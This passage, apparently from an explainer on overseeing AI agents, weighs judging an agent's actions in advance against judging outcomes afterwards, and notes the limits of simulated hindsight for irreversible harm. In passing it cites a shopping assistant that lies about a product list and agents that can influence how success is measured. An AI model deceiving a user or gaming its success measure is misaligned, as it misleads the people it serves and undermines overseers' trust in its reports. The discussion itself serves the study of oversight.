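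Judging afterwards is therefore better when the outcome arrives soon, is easy to check and is beyond the agent's control, especially if the agent knows more than the person rating it. Judging in advance is better when the overseer understands each step but the agent can influence how success is measured. For example, an overseer who could see the product list would catch the shopping assistant's lie before anyone bought the wrong television.

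People also need to judge an action in advance when it could cause irreversible harm, because a penalty afterwards comes too late to prevent it. Simulated hindsight avoids this problem only if the simulator can predict the harm.
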